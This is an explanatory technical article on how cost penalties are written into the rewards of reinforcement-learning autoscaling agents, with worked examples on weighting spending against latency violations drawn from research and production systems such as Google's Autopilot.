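# Cost-aware rewards for autonomous resource-scaling agents: penalties that are too weak, too strong or open to gaming

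## What does a resource-scaling agent do, and what does its reward tell it?

A resource-scaling agent is a program that decides by itself how much computing capacity a service or task gets. It adds capacity when demand rises and removes it when demand falls, which engineers call autoscaling. Cloud providers charge for capacity as long as it runs, and a service with too little of it slows down or fails, so every decision trades performance against money. Many of these programs follow fixed rules. Others use reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a number after each one (the reward) and gradually shifts towards actions that bring a higher total. A reward that leaves out spending gives the agent no incentive to save money, so designers add a cost penalty, the part of the reward that falls as spending rises. The penalty's size and form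 largely determine how the trained agent spends.

### One service over one day

An online shop might run on several identical copies of its program, called replicas, which share the incoming requests. The operator has a measurable speed target, a kind of service-level objective (SLO). *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark study of learned autoscalers, uses an SLO that requires 95% of requests to finish within 500 milliseconds and fewer than 5% to fail. The study's simulator includes a small model of a web service, fitted to measurements from a test cluster. In this model, a replica's processor (CPU) utilisation, in percent, is 5 plus 0.7 times the requests per minute it handles. The response time that 95% of requests stay under is 50 milliseconds plus 0.08 times that load to the power 1.5, with an exponential rise once the replicas are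 overloaded.

Suppose the shop gets 60 requests a minute for eight hours at night, 270 for ten hours during the day and 540 for six hours in the evening. At night one replica is enough, running at 47% utilisation and answering within about 87 milliseconds. In the evening six replicas each handle 90 requests a minute, run at 68% and answer within about 118 milliseconds.

With only three replicas in the evening, each would receive 180 requests a minute, well above the 136 or so at which its processor is fully busy. Response times would then climb steeply, and the shop would probably miss its SLO until more capacity arrived. A decision step in which the service misses its SLO is a violation. The cost of a violation depends on the business, and could come from abandoned purchases or a contractual penalty.

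Running too many replicas wastes money. Six replicas at night would run at 12% utilisation and cut the response time from 87 to 53 milliseconds, which few customers would notice. Keeping six all day takes 144 replica-hours, against 74 for a schedule that follows the traffic, so the bill nearly doubles. Operators long accepted this waste. Tesauro, Das and colleagues (2005), in *Utility-Function-Driven Resource Allocation in Autonomic Systems*, describe massive over-provisioning as the traditional protection against spikes in demand.

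### The threshold rule

The simplest autoscaler compares a measurement with a target. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running replicated services, has one built in, and Wang, Alam and Ullah (2026), in *ScaleBench*, report that it remains the most widely adopted autoscaler on that platform. The official documentation, Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, gives the rule:

desired replicas = current replicas × (current CPU utilisation ÷ target utilisation), rounded up

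Suppose the target is 70% utilisation and the shop's daytime traffic grows from 270 to 360 requests a minute. Three replicas now handle 120 each and run at 89%. The rule gives 3 × 89 ÷ 70 = 3.8, which rounds up to four. With four replicas, utilisation drops to 68%, and the autoscaler makes no further change because by default it ignores deviations of up to 10% from the target. It repeats the calculation every 15 seconds. Before removing replicas, it uses the highest count it recommended in the last five minutes, so that it doesn't remove replicas during a short lull and start them again a moment later.

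A sudden jump in traffic is harder to handle. If traffic doubles from 270 to 540 within seconds, the service needs six replicas instead of three. But the benchmark's model caps utilisation at 100%, so the first calculation gives 3 × 100 ÷ 70, which rounds up to five. Only the next round reaches six, and in a real cluster each new replica also needs time to start. *VERA* (2026), a paper on scaling memory by reinforcement learning, criticises threshold rules more generally because they react only after utilisation has crossed the limit and need manual tuning for each application.

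The formula contains no price, so the operator sets the balance between speed and spending indirectly, through the target. In the ScaleBench experiment, on a demonstration shop with a daily traffic cycle compressed into 36 minutes, 1.00% of requests took longer than 500 milliseconds with a 50% target and 4.71% with an 80% target. The lower target did better because it made the autoscaler scale more aggressively. A lower target should also reduce slow requests on other services, but the percentages will differ because the experiment covered one application under one traffic pattern. Another autoscaler in the same test, PBScaler, exceeded the 500-millisecond limit on 29.50% of requests despite high replica counts, apparently because it added capacity where it did not relieve the delay.

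### The learning agent

Wang, Gwon and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Cloud Provisioning on AWS using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, objected that threshold rules make users specify how to reach a goal when users can more easily state the goal itself. One of their example goals is to cut spending as far as possible without raising average response time by more than 2%. In reinforcement learning, the designer expresses the goal as a reward, and training produces the scaling rule.

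In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, for example, the agent observes six numbers every 15 seconds: CPU utilisation, memory use, request rate, response time, error rate and the current replica count. It then adds one or two replicas, removes one or two, or does nothing. Its reward after each step is always negative and consists of a penalty for each running replica, plus a further penalty if the step was a violation. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on its observations. A threshold formula written by a person is also a policy.

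Training aims at the total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. Garí, Monge and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Application Autoscaling in the Cloud*, give the standard definition of this total, the discounted return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, normally below 1. The choice of γ matters for scaling because a new replica costs money at once, but its benefit may come only after it has started and the traffic has arrived. With γ at 0.99 and five-minute steps, the setting of the simplest learner in the 2017 study, a reward one hour away keeps about 89% of its weight. With γ at 0.5 and 2.5-second steps, a reward ten seconds away keeps 6%, so the agent has little reason to prepare for a traffic surge that is minutes away.

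*Online Resource Allocation Using Decompositional Reinforcement Learning* (Tesauro, 2005) describes a simple early system that learned a policy by trial and error. The system kept a table of 650 entries, one for each combination of demand level and number of servers. Each entry estimated the discounted return that follows from that combination. For example, if an entry is −4, the next reward is −3, and the next combination's entry is −6, then a discount factor of 0.5 gives a new estimate of −3 + 0.5 × (−6) = −6. With a learning rate of 0.2, the entry moves a fifth of the way from −4 to −6, to −4.4. The system usually chose the server allocation with the highest estimated value, but one time in ten it chose at random, because otherwise it might never discover that an untried allocation was better.

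Newer agents replace the table with a neural network, which can handle many more observations and generalise to situations that did not come up in training. They also need a lot of training. The benchmark's training run of 50,000 steps corresponds to almost nine days of decisions at 15-second intervals, and many of the early decisions are poor, so developers usually prefer to train agents in a simulator.

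### Why latency and money need one scale

On bursty traffic, Zhang and colleagues compared a learned agent with a calibrated baseline, a threshold rule tuned to realistic production settings. The agent had 54% fewer violations and cost 24% more. These relative figures are safer to use than the absolute ones, because the reported number of violations for some failed agents exceeds the 240 decision steps in a run. Whether the learned agent was better depends on how much money it is worth to avoid a violation.

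A person can judge case by case how to weigh milliseconds against dollars. A standard reinforcement-learning agent receives a single number, the reward, at each step and is trained only to increase it. The reward formula therefore has to combine milliseconds and dollars at some exchange rate, and whoever writes the formula sets that rate, even without thinking about it.

The simplest form has two weights, a charge for each replica in each step and a charge for each violation. Compare two ways of running the shop for an hour, or 240 steps. The cautious plan keeps three replicas throughout and has no violations. The lean plan keeps two and has 12 violations. Leaving out discounting, the totals are:

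| Charge per replica-step | Charge per violation | Cautious plan | Lean plan | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | −7.2 | −16.8 | Cautious |
| 0.1 | 1 | −72 | −60 | Lean |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | −7.2 | −6 | Lean |

In the second row, the penalty for spending is ten times what it is in the first, and in the third, the penalty for violations is a tenth of what it is in the first. Both changes reverse the preference. Every figure in the second row is ten times its counterpart in the third, and multiplying a whole reward by a positive constant multiplies every plan's total by that constant, with or without discounting, so the two rows rank plans identically. Only the ratio of the weights affects which policy is best, so strengthening the cost penalty has the same effect on that choice as weakening the violation penalty by the same factor.

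One number can therefore stand for both weights. The spending weight, w, is the cost penalty per unit of spending divided by the penalty for a violation. In the first row w is 0.01, so a violation weighs as much as 100 replica-steps. In the other two rows w is 0.1, so a violation weighs as much as ten. A cost penalty is too weak or too strong only relative to the violation penalty, so an operator whose agent gives the service too few resources can lower the cost penalty or raise the violation penalty. The operator also needs to state the unit of spending, because 0.01 per replica-step and 0.01 per dollar are different weights.

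The overall size of the reward affects training, because learning algorithms can become unstable when rewards are very large or vary widely. Zhang and colleagues therefore rescale their rewards to lie between −1 and 0. This helps the algorithm find a good policy without changing which policies count as good.

### From server allocation to cloud bills

Researchers at IBM developed methods for learned server allocation in the mid-2000s, as part of a programme on "autonomic computing", meaning computer systems that manage themselves. Tesauro's table ran in a prototype data centre where two or three applications competed for five servers. One application simulated online share trading, earning payments for fast responses and incurring penalties for very slow ones. Another ran long calculations in the background. All the payments had to be on a common scale of value, "such as dollars". After a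 night of training, the system did as well as, or slightly better than, allocation based on queuing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. The scheme had no separate charge for using a server. The data centre already owned its machines, and giving one to the trading site meant losing whatever the background job would have earned with it.

Training on a live system risked poor service while the agent learned. In *A Hybrid Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomic Resource Allocation*, Tesauro, Jong and colleagues (2006) avoided this by letting a queuing model run the data centre and training a neural network on a record of its decisions and their results. With three applications and eight servers, the network earned 10.0% and 11.9% more than the best queuing models in two traffic scenarios. When a reassigned server took 4.5 seconds to become available, the advantage grew to 16.4% and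 27.9%. In the second scenario, under very heavy load, the queuing model had swung between giving one trading site seven servers and giving it one, and lost service time at each switch. The trained network held the allocation steady at five. Such delayed consequences are the best argument for learning a policy over many steps instead of optimising each step separately.

A year later, Tesauro, Das and colleagues (2007) included an explicit penalty for consumption in *Managing Power Consumption and Performance of Computing Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They subtracted electrical power from a performance score, using a coefficient to set the relative value of the two, and noted that a larger coefficient would make the best policy accept more frequent violations to save power. Once companies rented machines by the hour, the amount to subtract became the rental bill. In *A Comparison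 of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Fuzzy Cloud Auto-Scaling*, Arabnejad, Pahl and colleagues (2017) based their reward on SLO violations and on the resources acquired, which directly determine cost. In 2020, Garí and colleagues surveyed 21 articles on learned autoscaling, none of which dealt jointly with how many machines to rent and which task to put on each.

In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent maximises its reward while keeping another quantity under a limit, and researchers call that quantity a "cost" even when it isn't money. The 2007 power study mentions such a design as an alternative, in which the agent would maximise a pure performance score under a limit on total power, so the "cost" would be in watts. A designer could also reward an autoscaler for saving money and put the limit on SLO violations. The violations would then be the "cost", and an agent with a low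 cost in this sense might still run up a large bill. It is safer to call the limited quantity the "constraint cost" and keep "spending" for money.

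## How is spending written into the reward?

Designers of autoscaling agents agree that the reward should reflect both performance and spending, but they measure the two in different ways. Some penalise the agent for each running replica, while others reward high CPU utilisation. Some stop counting savings as soon as the service is slow. These differences matter because the agent learns only from the quantities in the formula, so it isn't penalised for anything the designer leaves out.

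### A price per replica and a charge per violation

The simplest form is the one behind the earlier comparison of the shop's cautious and lean plans:

r = −(c × n + λ × v)

Here n is the number of running replicas, c is the charge for each replica, and λ (lambda) is the charge for a violation. The variable v is 1 if the step was a violation and 0 otherwise. The spending weight w is c divided by λ. If the service runs on machines with different prices, the designer can replace c × n with the bill for the step.

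The formula leaves out how bad a violation is. With an SLO of 500 milliseconds, a response time of 501 milliseconds gets the same penalty as one of five seconds. The formula also has no term for starting and stopping replicas, so an agent that adds and removes the same replica every few steps is penalized no more than one that holds steady at the same average count, unless the switching causes violations.

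A variant charges only for overspending. *HGraphScale* (2025), a paper on scaling applications made up of many small services, uses this objective for a period of operation:

objective = −average response time − ρ × max(0, cost − budget)

The factor ρ (rho) sets how heavily each dollar above the budget is penalized. With a budget of $100, bills of $60 and $100 both incur no penalty, so an agent scores higher by spending the extra $40 if that shortens the response time even slightly. This suits an operator who has already set the money aside, but not one who wants the lowest bill that still provides adequate service.

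### Utilisation in place of money

Other designers reward the agent for keeping its capacity busy. *FIRM* (2020) describes a system that adjusts the resource limits of microservices, the small programs that together make up a larger application. Qiu, Mao and colleagues, in *AWARE*, reuse its reward for an agent that changes both resource limits and the number of replicas. They write it as:

r = α × SP × |R| + (1 − α) × ΣRU

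- R is the set of resources, such as CPU and memory, and |R| is the number of resources in the set.
- RU is the utilisation of one resource, as a fraction of its limit, and Σ adds the fractions up. The original FIRM formula divides usage by the limit explicitly.
- SP, for "SLO preservation", is the SLO's target divided by the measured value. It is 1 if the service meets the target or has none. With a target of 500 milliseconds and a response time of 1,000, SP is 0.5. (For throughput, where higher is better, the designer has to turn the ratio round.)
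- α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets the importance of the SLO relative to utilisation.

Multiplying SP by |R| puts the two parts on the same scale. With two resources, each part can reach at most 2 before weighting.

Suppose a generous allocation meets the target with CPU at 50% and memory at 40%, while a tight one takes twice the permitted time with CPU at 90% and memory at 70%. With α at 0.5, the generous allocation scores 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45 and the tight one scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1.3. The tight allocation scores higher once α falls below about 0.41.

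This reward has no price term. For a fixed amount of traffic on identical machines, fewer replicas mean higher utilisation, so utilisation and spending rank allocations in the same order. But the penalty for an extra replica depends on the size of the service. In the online shop example, adding a second replica at night lowers utilisation by 21 points, from 47% to 26%. Adding a seventh in the evening lowers it from 68% to 59%, and a service ten times as large would lose about one point by adding a 61st. Each extra replica costs the same, so a utilisation reward with fixed weights does less to limit spending as the service grows. It also gives equally busy machines the same score, even if one is cheap and the other expensive.

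An agent rewarded for utilisation can still make real savings. In tests on demonstration applications, FIRM's agent requested 29% to 62% less CPU than two rule-based autoscalers and had far fewer SLO violations.

A simpler version combines utilisation with a fixed charge per violation. Kumar, Verma and Buyya (2026), in *Stability-Aware Proactive Autoscaling Using a Double Deep Q-Network in Cloud Computing Environments*, use:

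r = 1.0 × CPU utilisation − 2.0 × v

In this paper, a violation is a response time above four seconds. If utilisation runs from 0 to 1, as the paper's normalisation of its data suggests, no gain in utilisation can offset a violation in the same step, but gains over many steps can. An agent that raises utilisation by 20 percentage points in every step gains 0.2 per step, enough to offset a violation in one step out of ten. In the simulated tests, the full system reached 52.23% CPU utilisation, and 11.81% of requests exceeded the limit.

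### Efficiency measured against a target

A reward for utilisation pushes the agent towards full load, and only the performance part of the formula holds it back. Designers can instead reward the agent for staying near a chosen level. Shaikh, Reali and Femminella (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, do this for serverless functions, small programs that a platform starts on demand, on computers close to the user. Their reward is a weighted sum:

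r = 0.55 × latency score + 0.25 × efficiency score + 0.12 × success score + 0.08 × stability score

The success score depends on the share of requests that the service answers correctly. The efficiency score is 1 if CPU utilisation u is within ten percentage points of the target T, and otherwise follows a bell-shaped curve, exp(−((u − T) ÷ 50)²). With a target of 90% and utilisation of 60%, the efficiency score is 0.70, which lowers the total reward by less than 0.08.

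The agent chooses its own CPU utilization target (30%, 50%, 70% or 90%) and passes it to Kubernetes' built-in autoscaler. The formula measures how well the agent meets that target, but not how much it spends. A service running at 30% with a target of 30% gets the full efficiency score, as does one running at 90% with a target of 90%, although the first needs about three times as much CPU capacity for the same work.

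Shaikh and colleagues chose this deliberately. They argue that targeting one fixed level of utilisation often makes the agent and the underlying autoscaler work against each other. In their tests on two clusters, the agent matched the latency of KEDA, a widely used event-driven autoscaler, with 75% fewer replica-steps. Leaving out the price did not make the agent spend more than KEDA in these tests, though the comparison does not show which part of the reward kept spending down.

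The weights were set by trial and error, with latency as the first priority. Raising and lowering each weight by 50% did not change the ranking of the tested autoscalers. But this check rescored finished runs without retraining the agents, so it does not show how an agent trained with different weights would behave.

### Penalties that grow with the delay

A fixed penalty per violation gives the agent no reason to prefer a slightly slow service to a very slow one. A graded penalty does, and its shape determines how many mild violations weigh as much as one severe one. *RAPID* (Penney, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets the penalty to the ratio of latency to its target, capped at 2.5. The table compares this penalty with a fixed one and with penalties based on the excess (the ratio minus 1), for a target of 500 milliseconds.

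| Response time | Fixed penalty | Excess | Squared excess | RAPID's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 550 ms | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 ms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5,000 ms | 1 | 9 | 81 | 2.5 |

Under the linear penalty, one step at five seconds counts as much as 90 steps at 550 milliseconds. Under the quadratic penalty, it counts as much as 8,100 such steps, so an agent would accept thousands of mild violations to avoid one severe one. Under RAPID's penalty, the equivalent is just over two steps.

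RAPID's agent divides a server between a high-priority workload and background jobs. Penney and colleagues cap the penalty because very large values make learning noisy, and because they expect every severe violation to require restricting the background jobs as far as possible. The cap leaves the agent no incentive to distinguish a latency of three times the target from one of thirty times. That does little harm if the right action is the same in both cases, but it would matter more for an agent that could still shorten a long outage by spending more.

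A penalty can also start before the service misses its latency target (SLO). *A Dynamic Vertical Scaling Strategy for Distributed Stream Processing Applications* (dos Santos, Kayser and Ferreto, 2026) adds a quadratic risk penalty that grows from a "safe" latency up to the SLO. For the paper's 180-millisecond SLO, if the safe latency were 140 milliseconds and the penalty reached its maximum of 0.5 at the SLO, the penalty would be 0.125 at 160 milliseconds and 0.28 at 170. This encourages the agent to keep a margin below the SLO, which costs money even when demand is steady.

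The severity of a violation can be measured by its duration as well as by delay. *ReLeaSER* (2020) presents an agent that sets the safety margin when a cloud provider uses otherwise idle capacity. Its reward is the value of the resources saved minus a penalty. The penalty is a percentage of the potential saving, and that percentage depends on how long violations lasted within a 24-hour window, as in a contract that gives customers larger refunds for longer outages. The penalty for another minute of violation therefore depends on how many minutes of violation have already occurred in that window.

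### Savings that count only while the SLO is met

With a price per replica and a fixed violation charge, the agent can still earn reward by removing replicas while the service is failing. Suppose the shop has three replicas when evening traffic arrives, and no new one can start before the next step. That step will be a violation whatever the agent does. The charge λ is the same with two replicas as with three, so removing one raises the immediate reward by c. A well-trained agent should foresee that this would make later steps worse.

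Designers can reward savings only when the service meets its SLO. In RAPID, the agent earns a positive reward for giving processor speed and memory bandwidth to background jobs, but earns nothing for this once the system measures or predicts an SLO violation.

The reward of dos Santos and colleagues takes the idea further. Their agent manages programs that process continuous streams of data, such as sensor readings. Every second it raises, lowers or keeps the CPU allocation of each task. Its reward adds up seven parts:

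| What the part measures | Range | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the SLO, or severity of the violation | −5 to 0.5 | Always |
| Closeness to the SLO | −0.5 to 0 | SLO met |
| Low total CPU allocation | 0 to 1.5 | SLO met |
| Change in total CPU since the last step | −0.25 to 0.25 | SLO met |
| Unnecessary changes to task allocations | −0.05 to 0 | Always, but weaker during a violation |
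| Falling latency and return to the SLO | −1 to 1 | During and just after a violation |
| Adding CPU to tasks under pressure | −0.5 to 0.5 | During a violation |

A final rule limits the total reward to between −6 and 2.5. While the SLO is met, the largest term is the 1.5 for a low CPU allocation, so the agent has a strong reason to save CPU. During a violation, that term drops to zero and the agent instead earns reward for adding CPU in the right place.

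Even so, the design does not guarantee that the SLO takes priority, as dos Santos and colleagues acknowledge. Savings over many good steps can outweigh the loss from a bad one. The reward for a single step can fall by at most 8.5, from 2.5 to −6. If a leaner allocation earns 0.2 more per step, it gains 20 over 100 steps, ignoring discounting, which more than offsets one additional violation of the worst kind.

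In simulation, the trained agents violated the SLO in 0.03% to 0.30% of one-second intervals, depending on the application and workload. VRebalance, an existing autoscaler for such programs, violated it in 1.01% to 8.73%. The agents also used less CPU in three of the four combinations. However, they had an advantage because they made decisions every second, while VRebalance made them every minute. Dos Santos and colleagues also did not test the seven parts separately, so it is unknown how much the conditional savings contributed.

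### Charges for changing the allocation

A new replica takes time to start, and moving a task to another machine interrupts it. Shaikh and colleagues use the stability score to discourage frequent or large changes. Each replica added or removed lowers the score by 0.1 if the change involves at most two replicas, and by 0.5 if it involves more, so changing two replicas lowers the score by 0.2 and changing three lowers it by 1.5.

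Adding six replicas at once incurs a stability penalty of 3, or 0.24 after applying the weight of 0.08. Adding them two at a time reduces the weighted penalty to about 0.05 but takes three of the system's one-minute steps. When the service becomes overloaded, the latency score can fall from 1 to −1, which lowers the reward by 1.1 per step after weighting. The agent should therefore still add all six at once if this prevents even one minute of severe overload. The stability penalty has no upper limit, however, and for a jump of 28 replicas it reaches 1.12, slightly more than the penalty for one minute of severe overload.

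These penalties are the same for adding and removing replicas, although an operator may care much more about slow additions, which hurt users, than about slow removals, which only waste money. The stream-processing reward partly accounts for this by reducing the scaling penalty during a violation.

Kumar and colleagues leave penalties for scaling changes out of the reward and limit the changes afterwards. Their agent chooses whether to scale up, scale down or do nothing, and a separate component then closes only 60% of the gap between the current and required number of replicas. This keeps the reward simple, but the agent has no direct incentive to request fewer changes.

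### The level of spending and its change

A charge for scaling depends on the size of a change, whether up or down. A reward can also include the signed change in spending, so that an increase lowers the reward and a decrease raises it. Over time, this adds up to a very different total from a charge on spending itself.

Let x₀ be spending before the first step and x₁, x₂ and so on up to x_T the spending in each step after that. A reward that charges for the level subtracts c × (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_T), which grows with every step in which money flows. A reward that charges for the change subtracts c times this sum:

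(x₁ − x₀) + (x₂ − x₁) + … + (x_T − x_T₋₁) = x_T − x₀

Each intermediate spending value is added once and subtracted once, so the total depends only on the initial and final spending, not on how long spending stayed high in between.

Suppose the shop goes from three replicas to 13 and later returns to three, with 15-second steps and a penalty of 0.01 per replica. If the penalty applies to the number of replicas running at each step, the ten extra replicas add 24 to the total penalty over an hour and 17,280 over a 30-day month. If it applies to the change in the number of replicas, the agent loses 0.1 when they start and gets 0.1 back when they stop, so the total is zero for both the hour and the month. If they are still running at the end, the total is 0.1 in both cases.

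Discounting restores a small part of the penalty. An agent that keeps an idle replica for one more step receives its refund one step later, when it is worth γc instead of c, so the agent loses (1 − γ)c. With γ at 0.99, this is a hundredth of what the agent would lose per step if the reward charged c per replica at every step. The remaining penalty disappears if the designer includes the discount factor in the difference, using c × (x₀ − γx₁) for the first step and the same form for later steps. Such terms, called potential-based, can guide an agent during training, but they don't change which policy is best, so they cannot serve as a penalty on spending.

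Whether a reward penalizes the level of spending or responds to changes in it depends on how the formula defines "cost". The agent in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning based Algorithm for Time and Cost Optimized Scaling* (2023) receives a reward based on the difference between the cluster's total machine cost just before an action and a set time after it. If that cost is a running bill, the difference is the money spent in between, so the reward penalizes the level of spending. If it is the current hourly rate, the reward depends on how much the rate changed. Two implementations that fit the same description can therefore train agents that spend very differently.

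The stream-processing reward contains both kinds of term. The term for the change in CPU is worth at most 0.25 per step. The term for a low total allocation is worth up to 1.5 and reduces the reward for as long as the allocation stays high. However, the change term is switched off during violations, so increases made then carry no penalty under that term, while later decreases still earn reward. The effects of increases and decreases no longer cancel, which could let the agent game the reward.

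### A production case: Google's Autopilot

*Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that sets CPU and memory limits for programs on Google's internal cloud and can change how many copies run. The programs it managed accounted for more than 48% of the resources used across Google's machines at the time. The cloud may shut down part of a program that exceeds its memory limit, so owners who set limits by hand tend to ask for far more than they need.

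One version of Autopilot chooses each limit L by minimising a cost with three parts:

cost(L) = w₁ × overruns + w₂ × underruns + w₃ × change

Overruns are recent usage measurements above the limit, and represent the harm to users when a program runs short of resources. Underruns are measurements below the limit, and represent spending on machines, electricity and staff. Older measurements count for less in both. The change term is 1 if L differs from the previous limit and 0 otherwise. It penalizes changes because a new limit can force a program to move to another machine.

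Suppose the last ten measurements of memory use, weighted equally, are 2 GB eight times, 3 GB once and 6 GB once. A 2 GB limit has two overruns and no underruns, since measurements equal to the limit count as neither. A 6 GB limit has no overruns and nine underruns. If we ignore the penalty for changing the limit, 6 GB has the lower penalty when an overrun weighs more than 4.5 times as much as an underrun. The formula counts overruns and underruns but not how large they are, so limits of 8 GB and 80 GB get the same penalty for underruns, with ten each.

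Autopilot runs many models of this kind, which differ in how fast they discount old measurements and how much safety margin they add. For each program, it selects the model with the lowest recent cost, plus a penalty for switching. The models are simple optimisation rules rather than deep reinforcement learning, and Rzadca and colleagues say only that the method borrows ideas from reinforcement learning. They compare it to the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a program repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the result of its own pick. Autopilot's task is easier because, once it knows how much memory a program used, it can usually calculate what every other limit would have cost.

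The weights correspond roughly to the money lost through poor service and the money spent on infrastructure. The engineers chose them by simulating Autopilot on saved usage records and searching exhaustively through possible weights, rather than taking them from a price list. They wanted much higher utilisation than the alternatives achieved, with about as many overruns and limit changes or slightly fewer. After each search they examined the programs with unusually bad results and, if the results were unacceptable, gave those programs more influence in the next round. The simulations were imperfect because usage in the saved records did not react to the new limits, whereas a real program might restart or lose users after a failure.

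In production, programs under this version of Autopilot left 23% of their requested memory unused on average. Programs with limits set by hand left 46% or 60% unused, depending on how strictly the cloud enforced the limits. Programs were not assigned to the two groups at random, and owners may have kept manual limits on the ones that were hardest to predict, so Rzadca and colleagues also followed 500 programs that switched to Autopilot in the same month. Their unused memory fell from the equivalent of 1,870 machines to 162, and the number of days on which a program ran out of memory at least once fell from 348 to 48.

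The savings should be judged together with the failures, because a limit of zero would have reduced unused memory even further, as Rzadca and colleagues point out. The cost-minimising version of Autopilot caused more out-of-memory failures than a simpler version that uses fixed statistics (0.013 per running copy per day against 0.002). Yet it caused fewer days with serious disruption to a program, 98 against 131 by one of the paper's definitions. Rzadca and colleagues designed it to accept occasional failures in programs with enough other copies to take over the work, in return for larger savings.

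## How large does the cost penalty need to be?

Autopilot's engineers found their weights by simulating many candidates. An operator who knows roughly how often a service misses its SLO at each replica count can instead calculate a sensible weight by comparing the price of one more replica with the violations it prevents. The calculation gets harder when a violation or the bill comes long after the decision that caused it, because discounting shrinks delayed penalties.

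### What one more replica is worth

The figures below are illustrative. They describe a service under steady traffic, where the chance of a violation in each step depends only on the number of replicas.

| Replicas | Chance of a violation per step | Violations per step that the last replica removes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | – |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
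| 6 | 0.0005 | 0.0015 |
| 7 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |

If the charge for a violation is 1, the charge per replica is simply the spending weight w. With n replicas and a violation chance of p(n), the average reward per step is:

average reward = −(p(n) + w × n)

Adding the nth replica reduces violations per step by p(n − 1) − p(n) and increases the spending charge by w, so it raises the reward only if the reduction is greater than w. The fourth replica removes 0.04 violations per step and the fifth removes 0.008. If w is 0.01, adding the fourth therefore raises the reward, but adding the fifth lowers it.

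| w | Best replica count | Violations per day at 15-second steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 58 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 288 |
| 1 | 1 | 5,760 |

In the last row, the service is in permanent violation. Running one replica scores −2 per step and running two scores −2.3, so an agent that leaves the service broken is following its reward correctly.

The operator doesn't need a precise value of w. Any weight between 0.008 and 0.04 gives four replicas, and the ranges for two, three, five and six replicas also span factors of about three to six. But choosing a weight in the wrong range can seriously affect users. Raising w from 0.001 to 0.1 only halves the replica count but increases violations a hundredfold.

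Checking one replica at a time works only if each replica removes fewer violations than the one before. This condition fails at the bottom of the table if the agent may run no replicas, because the service fails in every step with either zero or one replica, so the first replica removes no violations. The agent then has to compare the total reward for each option, and running no replicas (−1 per step) beats every other option once w exceeds 0.35. Setting a minimum replica count prevents the agent from choosing zero.

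### Turning prices into a weight

When both charges are in money, the weight is a simple ratio:

w = price of one replica for one step ÷ business loss from one violation

Suppose a replica costs $0.12 an hour, or $0.0005 per 15-second step. If an order earns the shop $10 and one violation in 200 loses an order, the average loss is $0.05 per violation. Dividing the replica's cost per step by this loss gives a w of 0.01, and the service should run four replicas. If one violation in 20 loses an order, the average loss rises to $0.50, w falls to 0.001, and the service should run six replicas.

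Google's *Embracing Risk*, a guide to setting reliability targets, applies the same reasoning to a whole service. In its example, a service earns $1 million, all requests are worth the same, and the company considers raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99%. The extra 0.09% of successful requests would be worth $900, so the improvement is worthwhile only if it costs less than that. Google says its advertising business is particularly well placed to make this calculation because successful and failed requests translate directly into revenue.

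The price of a replica is usually on a price list, but the loss per violation is much harder to find. Failures can damage trust and reputation, which Google describes as very hard to measure. Requests also differ in value. A failed sign-up may lose a customer, while a failed background check for new email may go unnoticed. Some failures may cause almost no loss, because users can't distinguish them from faults in their own internet connection. Google measured typical error rates of 0.01% to 1% for internet providers.

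A steady trickle of errors and a complete outage can do very different damage to a business, even when the same number of requests fail. A fixed penalty per violation treats 240 bad steps scattered over a month the same as an hour-long outage. Contracts create a similar problem. If Google promises an enterprise customer 99.9% availability per quarter and pays penalties for falling short, the loss from one more violation depends on how many came before it.

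An operator who can't estimate the loss from a violation can work backwards from a tolerable violation rate. In the first table, a 1% limit requires four replicas, which corresponds to w between 0.008 and 0.04. At $0.0005 per replica-step, that implies a loss of between 1.25 and 6.25 cents per violation. If the operator believes a violation costs a dollar, the 1% limit is too loose. Some algorithms automate this search by adjusting w during training until the agent meets a given limit.

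The weight also depends on how the reward measures violations. If the reward uses the share of slow requests instead of a 0-or-1 violation signal, a step with 5% slow requests counts as 0.05 instead of 1, and the violation weight has to be 20 times larger to have the same effect. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) reports this kind of dependence in a simulated grid with dangerous holes, where the algorithm needed a larger penalty weight to achieve similar results when each hole counted for less.

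### Violations that become unavoidable before they happen

So far, the replica count in one step has affected only that step. In practice, an agent may remove replicas shortly before a surge and then be unable to start new ones in time. The violation becomes unavoidable when the agent removes the replicas, while the service still looks healthy.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, calculate a penalty that is large enough for cases where a violation hasn't happened yet but can't be avoided. Their example is a car that is too close to a pedestrian and moving too fast to stop in time. They assume that the result of every action is predictable and that an unavoidable violation happens within H steps. They also assume that unsafe states are absorbing, meaning the agent can never leave them and receives −C at every step from then on.

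The proof compares the best possible result of an unsafe action with the worst possible result of a safe one. At best, the unsafe action earns the highest reward, r_max, for H steps and then −C forever. Its discounted total is:

(r_max × (1 − γ^H) − C × γ^H) ÷ (1 − γ)

At worst, the safe action earns the lowest reward, r_min, forever, for a total of r_min ÷ (1 − γ). The safe action is better in every case if:

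C > (r_max − r_min) ÷ γ^H − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1, this simplifies to C > 1 ÷ γ^H − 1. The required penalty grows exponentially with the delay, because discounting reduces the weight of a delayed penalty in the agent's decision.

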